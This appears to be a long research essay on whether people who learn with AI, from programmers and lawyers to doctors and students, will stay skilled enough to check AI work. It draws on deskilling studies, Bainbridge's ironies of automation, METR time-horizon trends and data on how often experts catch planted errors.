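In most of these experiments, people who used AI to support their thinking ended up about as skilled as people who had practised without it. The twelve engaged developers scored roughly the same as those without AI, the hint-seekers did about as well as the comparison group, and the hint-giving tutor prevented a loss in exam grades. These results suggest that learning with AI does not have to weaken skill, but a generation that learns this way would have to do better than match people who practised without AI to become more skilled than its elders.

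In chess, for example, Yao reports that *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Elo ratings measure players' strength relative to one another. A player with an 11-point advantage has an expected score of about 52 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. If the gains accumulated for ten years, the expected score would be about 65 per cent.

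A chess computer mostly replaces the opponent, so the learner still has to choose every move, and she soon finds out which ones were bad because she loses. Competitions also ban computers, so players who let a machine choose their moves in training would gain nothing in competition. Most of the improvement was among lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. Chess computers may therefore have helped ordinary players catch up without improving the best ones. But ratings are relative, so they would also stay flat if the best players all improved together.

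In Go, machines seem to have helped the best players too. Soon after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began to study with similar programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to judge moves from decades of professional games, and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared and more often played moves that nobody had tried before. Players may have memorised some of these new moves from the programs, especially in the opening, so better moves do not necessarily mean that they understood the game more deeply.

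Support of this kind can also work outside games. Yao describes a trial by Wambsganß and colleagues (2025) in which a system that gave students changing feedback instead of answers improved their arguing skills more than two other forms of computer support did. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports that call-centre staff handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they ever used it. They may have learned from the assistant, though some of the gain may have come from more time in the job.

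Errors in chess and Go show up in the result, and a call-centre worker learns quickly whether the customer is satisfied. Training with AI will therefore probably help people less in professions where feedback is slow than it has in games.

### Junior and senior patent lawyers

Patent law is one of those professions. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed practising patent lawyers for three months, much longer than the coding or fraction studies lasted. Under the plan registered with the American Economic Association (*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, AEA RCT Registry), junior and expert lawyers would draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI. They would do this twice, three months apart, and two raters who did not know how each piece had been produced would score it.

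According to Yao's summary of the drafting results, AI improved the lawyers' work while they had it, and junior lawyers with AI matched senior ones. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group. The junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster but did other juniors' work for them.

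This is the reverse of the chess result, in which weaker players gained most. A chess learner has to find her own moves in training and in competition, where a computer cannot play for her. A drafting assistant, by contrast, can write a finished paragraph for someone who would not have known how to start one. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn much from such help. A senior lawyer can compare the AI's wording with what she would have written, but a beginner has less to compare it with.

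If that is right, people who start out with AI are the least able to learn from it. However, some of the juniors did do better, though the average obscures this, and they might make good overseers. Their firms could not identify them from their AI-assisted drafts and would need another way to do so.

### Competitive programmers and contests without AI

Yao asked whether an exam without AI can distinguish these two groups. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and compete for a rating, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody supervises the users, and although Codeforces has banned AI in its rated contests since September 2024, it does not enforce the ban. Some users also compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. Competitors in both must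 qualify for the finals, which are supervised and held without AI.

Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised. He gave each user a score that rose if they solved more problems at the first attempt, needed fewer attempts per solved problem, and made fewer quick retries after a failure. Someone who pastes in generated solutions would probably show this pattern, since the code often works at once and is hard to repair quickly when it doesn't.

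Among users who had not reached either contest, those whose practice looked more AI-like improved less after ChatGPT appeared. Users who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain of 300. There was no clear relation among users who had reached one of the contests. The difference between the two groups was close to zero for people who had begun competing by 2018, and largest for those who began after GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, appeared in June 2021.

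In the ICPC, where nobody could use AI, the newer competitors whose practice had become more AI-like were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A one-standard-deviation larger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved per team, compared with an average of 4.8. This result is based on only 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates.

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds remove people who had AI do their practice for them, and that most of those who remain used it to support their practice. This would explain why AI-like practice is associated with higher skill in the remaining group. The lawyers' results fit this explanation, as does the difference in quiz scores between developers who delegated to AI and those who asked it questions.

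But Yao's measure does not distinguish the two kinds of AI use. A user who pasted in every solution and one who discussed each problem with an AI before solving it might both succeed at the first attempt. Yao infers which kind of use was more common from how well people in each group did, which is also what he wants to explain. Nobody watched people practise, which would have been a way to check this inference.

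The score may not reflect AI use. Yao found that practice was already changing before ChatGPT appeared, with no sudden jump when it did. People who entered between 2019 and June 2021, before either tool existed, practised much like later entrants at the same stage of their careers. The contrast between the newest and oldest users was also largest on fairly hard problems, where Yao expected AI to be least able to supply a correct first attempt. Habits may have changed for other reasons, such as better teaching material. Yao ruled out the possibility that the pattern is merely a sign of skill, since before AI stronger programmers showed it slightly less than weaker ones.

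The contrast between the two groups also depends on which users Yao counted. Competitors who had reached the contests were more likely than others to stop practising and drop out of the sample. When he included less active users, AI-like practice was associated with smaller rating gains among these competitors too.

The study also does not show whether programmers as a whole are becoming better or worse. A Codeforces rating is relative, so if everyone's skill fell by the same amount, the ratings would not change. Even if the contests separate the two groups, they may only reveal skill that people already had. Yao cannot say whether expecting such a contest also makes people practise properly, which matters for any school or employer considering one.

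### AI use and science scores in PISA 2025

Competitive programmers and patent lawyers are unusual learners. PISA 2025 covered a broader group, asking 15-year-olds how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. The OECD reports that 46 per cent of students in OECD countries used them at least weekly to help them learn, while 14 per cent hardly ever or never used them for any of the school purposes listed in the questionnaire.

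Students who used AI for a specific task, such as summarising a text, drafting an assignment or doing research, scored about 20 points lower in science on average than students who did not. The OECD equates this gap with about a year of schooling. But among students who used AI more generally "to help me learn", weekly users scored about the same as non-users after adjustment for family background, while those who used it almost daily or only occasionally scored lower, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

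This fits the distinction between replacing and supporting practice, since an AI that summarises a text does the reading the student was supposed to do. But "to help me learn" is vague. One student may mean asking for an explanation of photosynthesis, and another may mean asking for the answers to her homework.

The figures also cannot show that AI lowered anyone's score. PISA tested and questioned students only once, so nobody knows how the AI users would have scored without it. Students who struggle to understand a text have more reason to ask for a summary, so poor reading may lead to AI use. The size of the gap suggests that this explains part of it. ChatGPT had been available for less than three years, so if it had caused a whole year's loss, these students would have missed over a third of what they would normally have learned in that time.

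Non-users more often came from disadvantaged homes, so family wealth cannot explain why they scored higher. But students who did not use AI for specific tasks were more likely to seek help with their work than those who used it occasionally, and many were highly motivated. Such students might do well whether or not they use a chatbot.

About six in ten students in PISA said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that, among students who used AI daily, those whose teachers regularly asked them to do this scored 13 points higher in science than those who had no such regular tasks. This difference does not by itself show that teaching students to check AI makes frequent use harmless or even helpful.

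However, advantaged students get such lessons more often, and they tend to score higher anyway. The OECD notes that, across all students, assessing AI output in lessons has no average relation to science scores after adjustment for student and school background. Assessing ordinary online information has a positive one. Good schools may also be quicker to teach about AI, and confident students may be more likely to remember being asked to judge it.

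Even a proven gain in science scores would not show whether these students can check AI. PISA asked them how often they had practised judging AI-generated information, but did not report whether they could tell a correct AI answer from a wrong one.

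## What happens when the people who once did the work by hand are gone?

A profession takes decades to replace its members, and for much of that time, people who used to do the work themselves supervise its new machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) saw a danger in this. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* is about automated factories and aircraft, but its argument applies to any job in which people stop doing the work and start watching a machine do it.

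### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators slow and unreliable. They then leave the operators with whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge's case that this arrangement gets worse over time has five steps:

1. Once a machine controls the process, its operators seldom practise controlling it.
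2. Skills fade without use, so a former expert may no longer be one.
3. People learn to handle unusual faults only by running the process and seeing what their actions do.
4. Operators who once worked manually brought this knowledge with them, but those who start after automation have little chance to gain it.
5. Operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running does.

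Bainbridge had evidence for some of this. Studies of process operators had shown that experienced ones bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. These studies show that the skill is valuable, but not how quickly it fades. She based her claim that knowledge fades on the general finding that people best recall what they use often. She drew the third step partly from her own research on how operators learn, and partly from her judgement that people forget classroom teaching if they never apply it.

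She had no data for the fourth step, which concerns generational change. She reported "some concern" that automated plants depended on skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Nobody could have tested this prediction in 1983, because the former manual operators were still at work.

Bainbridge also described a problem that affects overseers whether or not they have done the work by hand. Experiments going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. If later overseers miss errors, poor attention may be the reason, and their predecessors might have missed the same errors.

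A study of accountants supports the claim that skills fade when people stop using them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes the study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki. The accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for over a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

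Direct evidence that experts lose skill while working with AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found only one such study in medicine. That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

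*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Nineteen doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. Each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

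Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. An earlier experiment had found that doctors' eyes move over less of the screen when such a system is running.

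The fall may have other explanations. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens, so they could not check whether the doctors were rushing.

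Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also raised the missing times in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, and thought the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment. Zhou added that the doctors' overall rate of 25.7 per cent was well below the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to stronger departments.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A trial elsewhere had shown that this system raises detection by about a fifth, so the assisted rate should have been about 34 per cent if neither doctors nor patients had changed. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI only partly made up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

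Much of the fall also came from five of the 19 doctors, all women, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be chance. Nobody has explained the difference between the two groups. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres' autumn rates had been unusually high by chance.

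### Studies in Japan and Norway

Two later studies did not find a loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

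In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had thirteen Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table compares the three studies. The number of Japanese doctors comes from *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
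|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 4,712 | 5,013 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | In some rooms, while others had it | Before getting it and after losing it |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

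Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma, adjusted for differences between patients, had fallen by 31 per cent. The Norwegian data are compatible with a fall of up to 24 per cent among the experienced doctors and 21 per cent among the others, so a lasting loss as large as Poland's is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres, rather than adenomas confirmed in a laboratory. Three of the less experienced doctors also did no more than 25 examinations each after losing the AI.

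Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Doctors who alternate between days with and without AI may search less carefully on the days without it, and recover once the AI is permanently removed. If so, the Polish doctors still had their skill but were not using it fully. This would still be bad for patients, and for any overseer who suddenly has to work without AI, but it would be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

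The question remains open. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura wrote that the studies differ too much in length, participants and method to allow definitive conclusions. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to letters about their paper, said they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle it.

None of the three studies tests Bainbridge's prediction about generations. The Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy long before the AI existed, the Japanese study left out novices, and even the less experienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 examinations.

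### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Budzyń and colleagues could look for a decline in skill because the doctors they studied had a record of working without AI. A doctor who has used AI since her first colonoscopy has no such record. If she misses growths that the AI also misses, her hospital won't see a decline, because her skill hasn't declined. She may not suspect a problem either, whereas an expert whose skill is declining can remember finding more growths.

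The two problems also differ in how people can recover from them. An expert who is out of practice still has a skill to recover, and the Norwegian doctors seem to have recovered theirs without special training. Someone who never had the skill must learn it from the beginning, and needs a teacher who has it. A profession could probably recover if all its members were out of practice, but if none of them had ever learned the skill, they would have to work it out again from books and recordings.

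Deskilling can appear within months, but a failure to learn skills in the first place may stay hidden for most of a career. Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years, supervisors have at least 25 years of experience, and newcomers from now on learn only with AI. For the next 25 years, every supervisor will have learned to do the work by hand. Over the following 15 years, people who learned only with AI will replace them all. An organisation that tested its supervisors in year 20 would find nothing wrong, even though the replacement would begin about five years later.

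Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, fear that this may happen in their field. In a letter about the Polish study, they warned that doctors who use AI may wait for its marks instead of searching systematically, and that trainees might therefore never develop the way of looking that distinguishes the best doctors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use agents for work they have not mastered may never gain the basic skills needed to step in when an agent fails.

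These are arguments rather than measured results, and the best evidence for them so far comes from the short experiments on learners, in which people who let AI do the work knew less afterwards. But a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which Okumura's reply cites, found that using a detection system in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. A system that marks a growth the trainee has overlooked gives her immediate feedback, which is what Bainbridge thought learners needed. AI probably speeds up that learning if the trainee searches for growths herself first, and replaces it if she doesn't.

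### Fewer first jobs

People can learn a profession through practice only if they have a job in it. Beginners usually get the simpler tasks, which are also the easiest for AI to take over.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among the young has widened steadily since August 2025, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a relative decline of 13 per cent, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

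The 19 per cent compares employment in exposed occupations with employment elsewhere, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that employers cut. The gap would also be 19 per cent if employment fell from 100 to 97 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 120 elsewhere. Employment seems to have both fallen in exposed occupations and risen elsewhere. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a blog summary of the research, reports that employment of young people was growing in jobs such as health aide and shrinking in software development and customer service.

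Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, describes an "ongoing debate" about AI's effects on the labour market. Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The 2025 analysis allowed for shocks to individual firms, so a company that stopped hiring at every level would not produce the result. But that adjustment would not rule out a cause that affected junior programmers in particular, such as firms moving routine programming abroad.

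Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why the young might suffer most. AI learns mainly from written material, so it may replace the book learning graduates bring to a first job more easily than the unwritten knowledge people gain at work. If so, employers still value experience but have less reason to hire the people who need to get it. Each firm can hope to recruit experts trained elsewhere, but if enough firms rely on others to do the training, there will eventually be too few experts to recruit.

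The effect on oversight may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Wladawsky-Berger notes that entry-level employment fell in jobs where AI mostly does the work itself and grew in jobs where it mostly helps people do the work, so beginners may be keeping the jobs where they learn the most. Firms may also hire the same people a few years later, or choose better candidates from a larger pool of applicants. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who missed out on a first job at 23 and see what they can do at 35.

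Enrolment has also declined in computer science, one of the fields exposed to AI, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from American colleges. Enrolment counts do not record students' reasons, so they cannot show whether AI caused the decline. The number of future experts may hardly change if the students who chose other subjects had mainly wanted a good salary. But if some of them would have become excellent engineers, the loss will show in the 2040s, when they would have reached senior posts.

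### Mentors who check instead of teaching

Beginners who do find a place need someone to teach them. In open-source software, which anyone may inspect and improve, experienced volunteers do much of this teaching by reviewing newcomers' code. The Google Summer of Code programme has paid newcomers to work with such mentors since 2005, and it relies on some of those newcomers returning as mentors.

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions of AI on the programme's private mailing list for mentors and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by the work they handed in, but AI has made that work much less informative. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors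 why they had made a change and received an answer written by AI.

Mentors made up for this by checking more, which left them less time to teach. One described 5,000-line submissions from contributors who expected a full review within two days. Another recalled debugging alongside a contributor as hard work that had helped both of them grow. When a contributor hands the bug to an AI, neither of them gets that practice. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer manage the extra work.

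AI also helped some mentors by preparing introductory material, summarising changes and giving newcomers quick comments while they waited for a person. One mentor who used AI-generated transcripts and summaries thought it would have been hard to manage the time three or four years earlier.

Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, so the study reports only what mentors believe about newcomers' learning. People with complaints are also more likely to write to a mailing list, and one withdrawal from a programme this large does not establish a trend. Comparing how many newcomers returned as mentors before and after AI became common would show whether the programme is failing to replace its mentors. Three of the researchers work at Google, which could presumably make this comparison.

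### Could new skills replace the old ones?

All of this matters less if later overseers will not need the old skills. Few programmers can read the machine code their software is turned into, and few drivers can repair an engine. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths can concentrate on moving the camera so that no part of the intestine stays hidden, and on deciding what to do about what she finds. They compare this with the arrival of calculators and autopilots, and see danger only where hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

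A survey of software developers gives some support to this view. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster and 37 per cent described work that had been out of reach. Another 12 per cent described a new kind of work, including directing agents, writing tests that an agent's output must pass, and recording their own standards for agents to follow. One developer said that AI now wrote over 90 per cent of the team's code while the developers acted as "a protective layer".

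Specifying what counts as a correct result is a supervisory skill that manual programming only partly taught. But Choudhuri and colleagues also warn of "hollow orchestrators", developers who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey cannot show whether a given developer is gaining that skill or becoming a hollow orchestrator, because it relied on self-reports, fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and the question covered only gains.

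Over three-quarters of these developers had also worked in the industry for more than five years, so they had learned to program before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They may direct agents well because they know from experience how software goes wrong. Their success does not show that someone who has never written a program unaided could do the same job, so Bainbridge's worry about the first automated plants applies here too.

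The comparison with machine code is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can ignore machine code because the program that produces it follows exact rules and almost never makes a mistake. Overseers no longer need an old skill when the machine hardly ever makes mistakes at that task, or when people can catch its mistakes in some other way. Arithmetic met the first condition once calculators became reliable. Finding adenomas does not yet meet either condition, since a growth that both the AI and the doctor overlook may stay unnoticed for years.

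A fair test would compare people who learned a job by hand with people who have always done it with AI, where both groups have the same years of experience. Both would check AI output containing planted errors, some familiar and some that neither group had met before. If those who had always used AI caught as many errors of both kinds, the skill of doing the job by hand would not matter for oversight, even if they did the job badly without AI. If they matched the others on familiar errors but missed the unfamiliar ones, they would seem competent in routine work but fail in the rare cases when an organisation most needs an overseer.

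Such a test will become harder to run. It needs people who learned to do the work by hand and are still early enough in their careers to match with newcomers, and hardly anyone in programming starts that way any more.

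## Can human skill rise as fast as AI does?

The third premise of the hope for AI natives is that their competence will grow at least as fast as the demands of checking AI. This could be false even if later overseers learn their subjects well and know how AI fails. AI clearly changes faster than the people overseeing it, since companies release new models every few months and a new generation takes over senior posts every few decades. How much this matters is less clear, because a system that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as hard to check.

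### Ten doublings during one degree

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and almost none of the week-long ones has a time horizon of two hours. To estimate time horizons, METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and compared those times with the models' success.

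Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while the best models of March 2025 managed about an hour on METR's earlier tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled roughly every seven months, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

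The table projects the horizon over a student's three-year degree at three doubling times, starting from 27 hours. The 12-month doubling time is hypothetical, and a working year means 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | Horizon at graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | about 1,000-fold | about 14 working years |
| 7 months | 5.1 | about 35-fold | about half a working year |
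| 12 months | 3 | 8-fold | about five working weeks |

This calculation extends a trend and isn't meant as a forecast. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for 25 years, they would double 83 times and end up far longer than the age of the universe. It therefore makes no sense to extend the trend across a human generation, and even three years may be too long.

The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long they would take people instead of timing anyone.

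The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which take about four months at the current pace. The doubling time itself could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data.

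### The fastest gains between human generations

The largest well-documented rise in test scores between generations is the Flynn effect. During the twentieth century, average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, per decade.

Some groups gained much faster. Flynn reported in 1987 that Dutch military conscripts had gained about 20 IQ points in the 30 years to 1982. If scores follow a bell curve, an average conscript of 1982 would have outscored about 91 per cent of those tested in 1952. More recently, England's 16-to-24-year-olds gained 19 points in numeracy in eleven years on the OECD's adult survey. If numeracy scores spread about as widely as the survey's problem-solving scores, that equals roughly six IQ points, which is nearly as fast as the Dutch gain.

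These gains were largest on abstract puzzles, such as finding the missing shape in a pattern, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn himself doubted that people's intelligence had risen as much as their scores. An overseer needs knowledge of a subject, and a generation that is better at pattern puzzles does not necessarily know more about that subject.

The rise has also partly reversed in some countries. In Norway, conscripts' scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both trends appeared among brothers in the same families, so the cause was probably in the men's surroundings, such as schooling or how they spent their time, rather than a change in which families had more children. The men who scored lower had grown up with more computers, but this does not show that computers caused the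 decline.

IQ points cannot be converted into time horizons, because an IQ score compares a person with other people, whereas a time horizon measures tasks by how long people take to do them. A thousandfold longer horizon therefore does not mean a thousand times more ability. The two trends still differ on any scale, because human scores rose for decades in some places and then levelled off or fell, and even the fastest gains took ten years or more to become large.

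### Doing a task and checking it

Time horizons measure how well AI does a task, but an overseer only has to check the result, which is often much easier. Suppose an AI agent makes a slow program run ten times faster, a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The overseer can time the old and new versions in a few minutes and confirm that they give the same answers on a set of examples. Those two checks might take no longer for a job that would take a skilled person 270 hours. For work like this, AI's time horizon could grow tenfold without the overseer needing any more skill.

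Suppose instead that the agent spends the equivalent of 27 hours on a report about whether a hospital should close a ward. The overseer can read it in half an hour, but she won't learn from it that the agent ignored the one study that supported the opposite conclusion. She would notice the omission only if she already knew the study or searched the literature herself, and a longer report gives her more to search for. Checking the report could take nearly as much work as writing it.

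According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Faster progress in AI affects oversight mainly by making errors easier or harder to detect. An overseer could keep up with a much more capable system if its errors stayed easy to spot, but fall behind a mediocre one whose errors were well hidden.

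How long a task takes is a poor guide to how easy its errors are to find. A mathematician may spend weeks searching for a one-page proof, and a computer can check some proofs in seconds. A two-line legal summary takes minutes to write, but checking whether it misstates a long judgment could take all afternoon.

### Work with a checkable answer and open-ended work

AI has also advanced unevenly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. Epoch AI, a research institute, likewise found that progress had sped up mainly in programming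 and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

METR's November tests included some of that harder work. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this harder work too. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it cannot yet estimate how fast models are improving at them.

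AI also does less well on tests of ordinary work than the 27-hour figure suggests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of employees. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex programming tasks involved in running models efficiently.

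In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such company data to argue that the famous trend greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. According to Faisal, Naam found this length to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. The task length for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied.

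Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He derived the benchmark estimates from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's direct tests of the same models. Employees may also give agents vague or impossible assignments, which no benchmark would include. But if he is even roughly right about the pace, the 12-month row of the table may describe everyday work better than the 3.6-month row.

This unevenness helps overseers in one respect, because AI is advancing fastest where tests can often show whether an answer is right, so human judgement matters least. In open-ended work, where overseers must rely on judgement, AI still makes mistakes that experts recognise. For example, when Kapoor and colleagues had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

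That advantage may not last. A reviewer can easily reject a paper that is clearly below standard, but needs more skill to judge AI papers once they are about as good as human ones. Much real work also combines parts that are easy to check with parts that are hard to check. A program may pass all its owner's tests and still expose customers' data because nobody thought to test for that.

### How many errors do skilled people find?

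Few studies directly measure how often experts notice mistakes in AI work. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each judgement. Given one planted error and one correct judgement, the experts agreed less with the error 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

However, they clearly disagreed with only 44 per cent of the planted errors, and with 10 per cent of the correct judgements. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives, in which the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40 per cent of the false negatives, in which it missed something that was there. Machines also have trouble noticing missing information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers and found that the only planted errors every system missed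 were deletions.

The experts also did not always act on the errors they noticed. They rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even where they had disagreed with it or where it was right. This matters less if an overseer only has to flag errors for someone else, and more if she makes the final decision.

These rates create a problem as AI improves. The table shows how an overseer with the same skill would handle 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and 1,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time.

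| | Wrong 1 time in 10 | Wrong 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 44 | about 4 |
| Errors she misses | 56 | about 6 |
| Correct outputs she flags by mistake | 90 | 99 |
| Share of her flags that are real errors | 33% | 4% |

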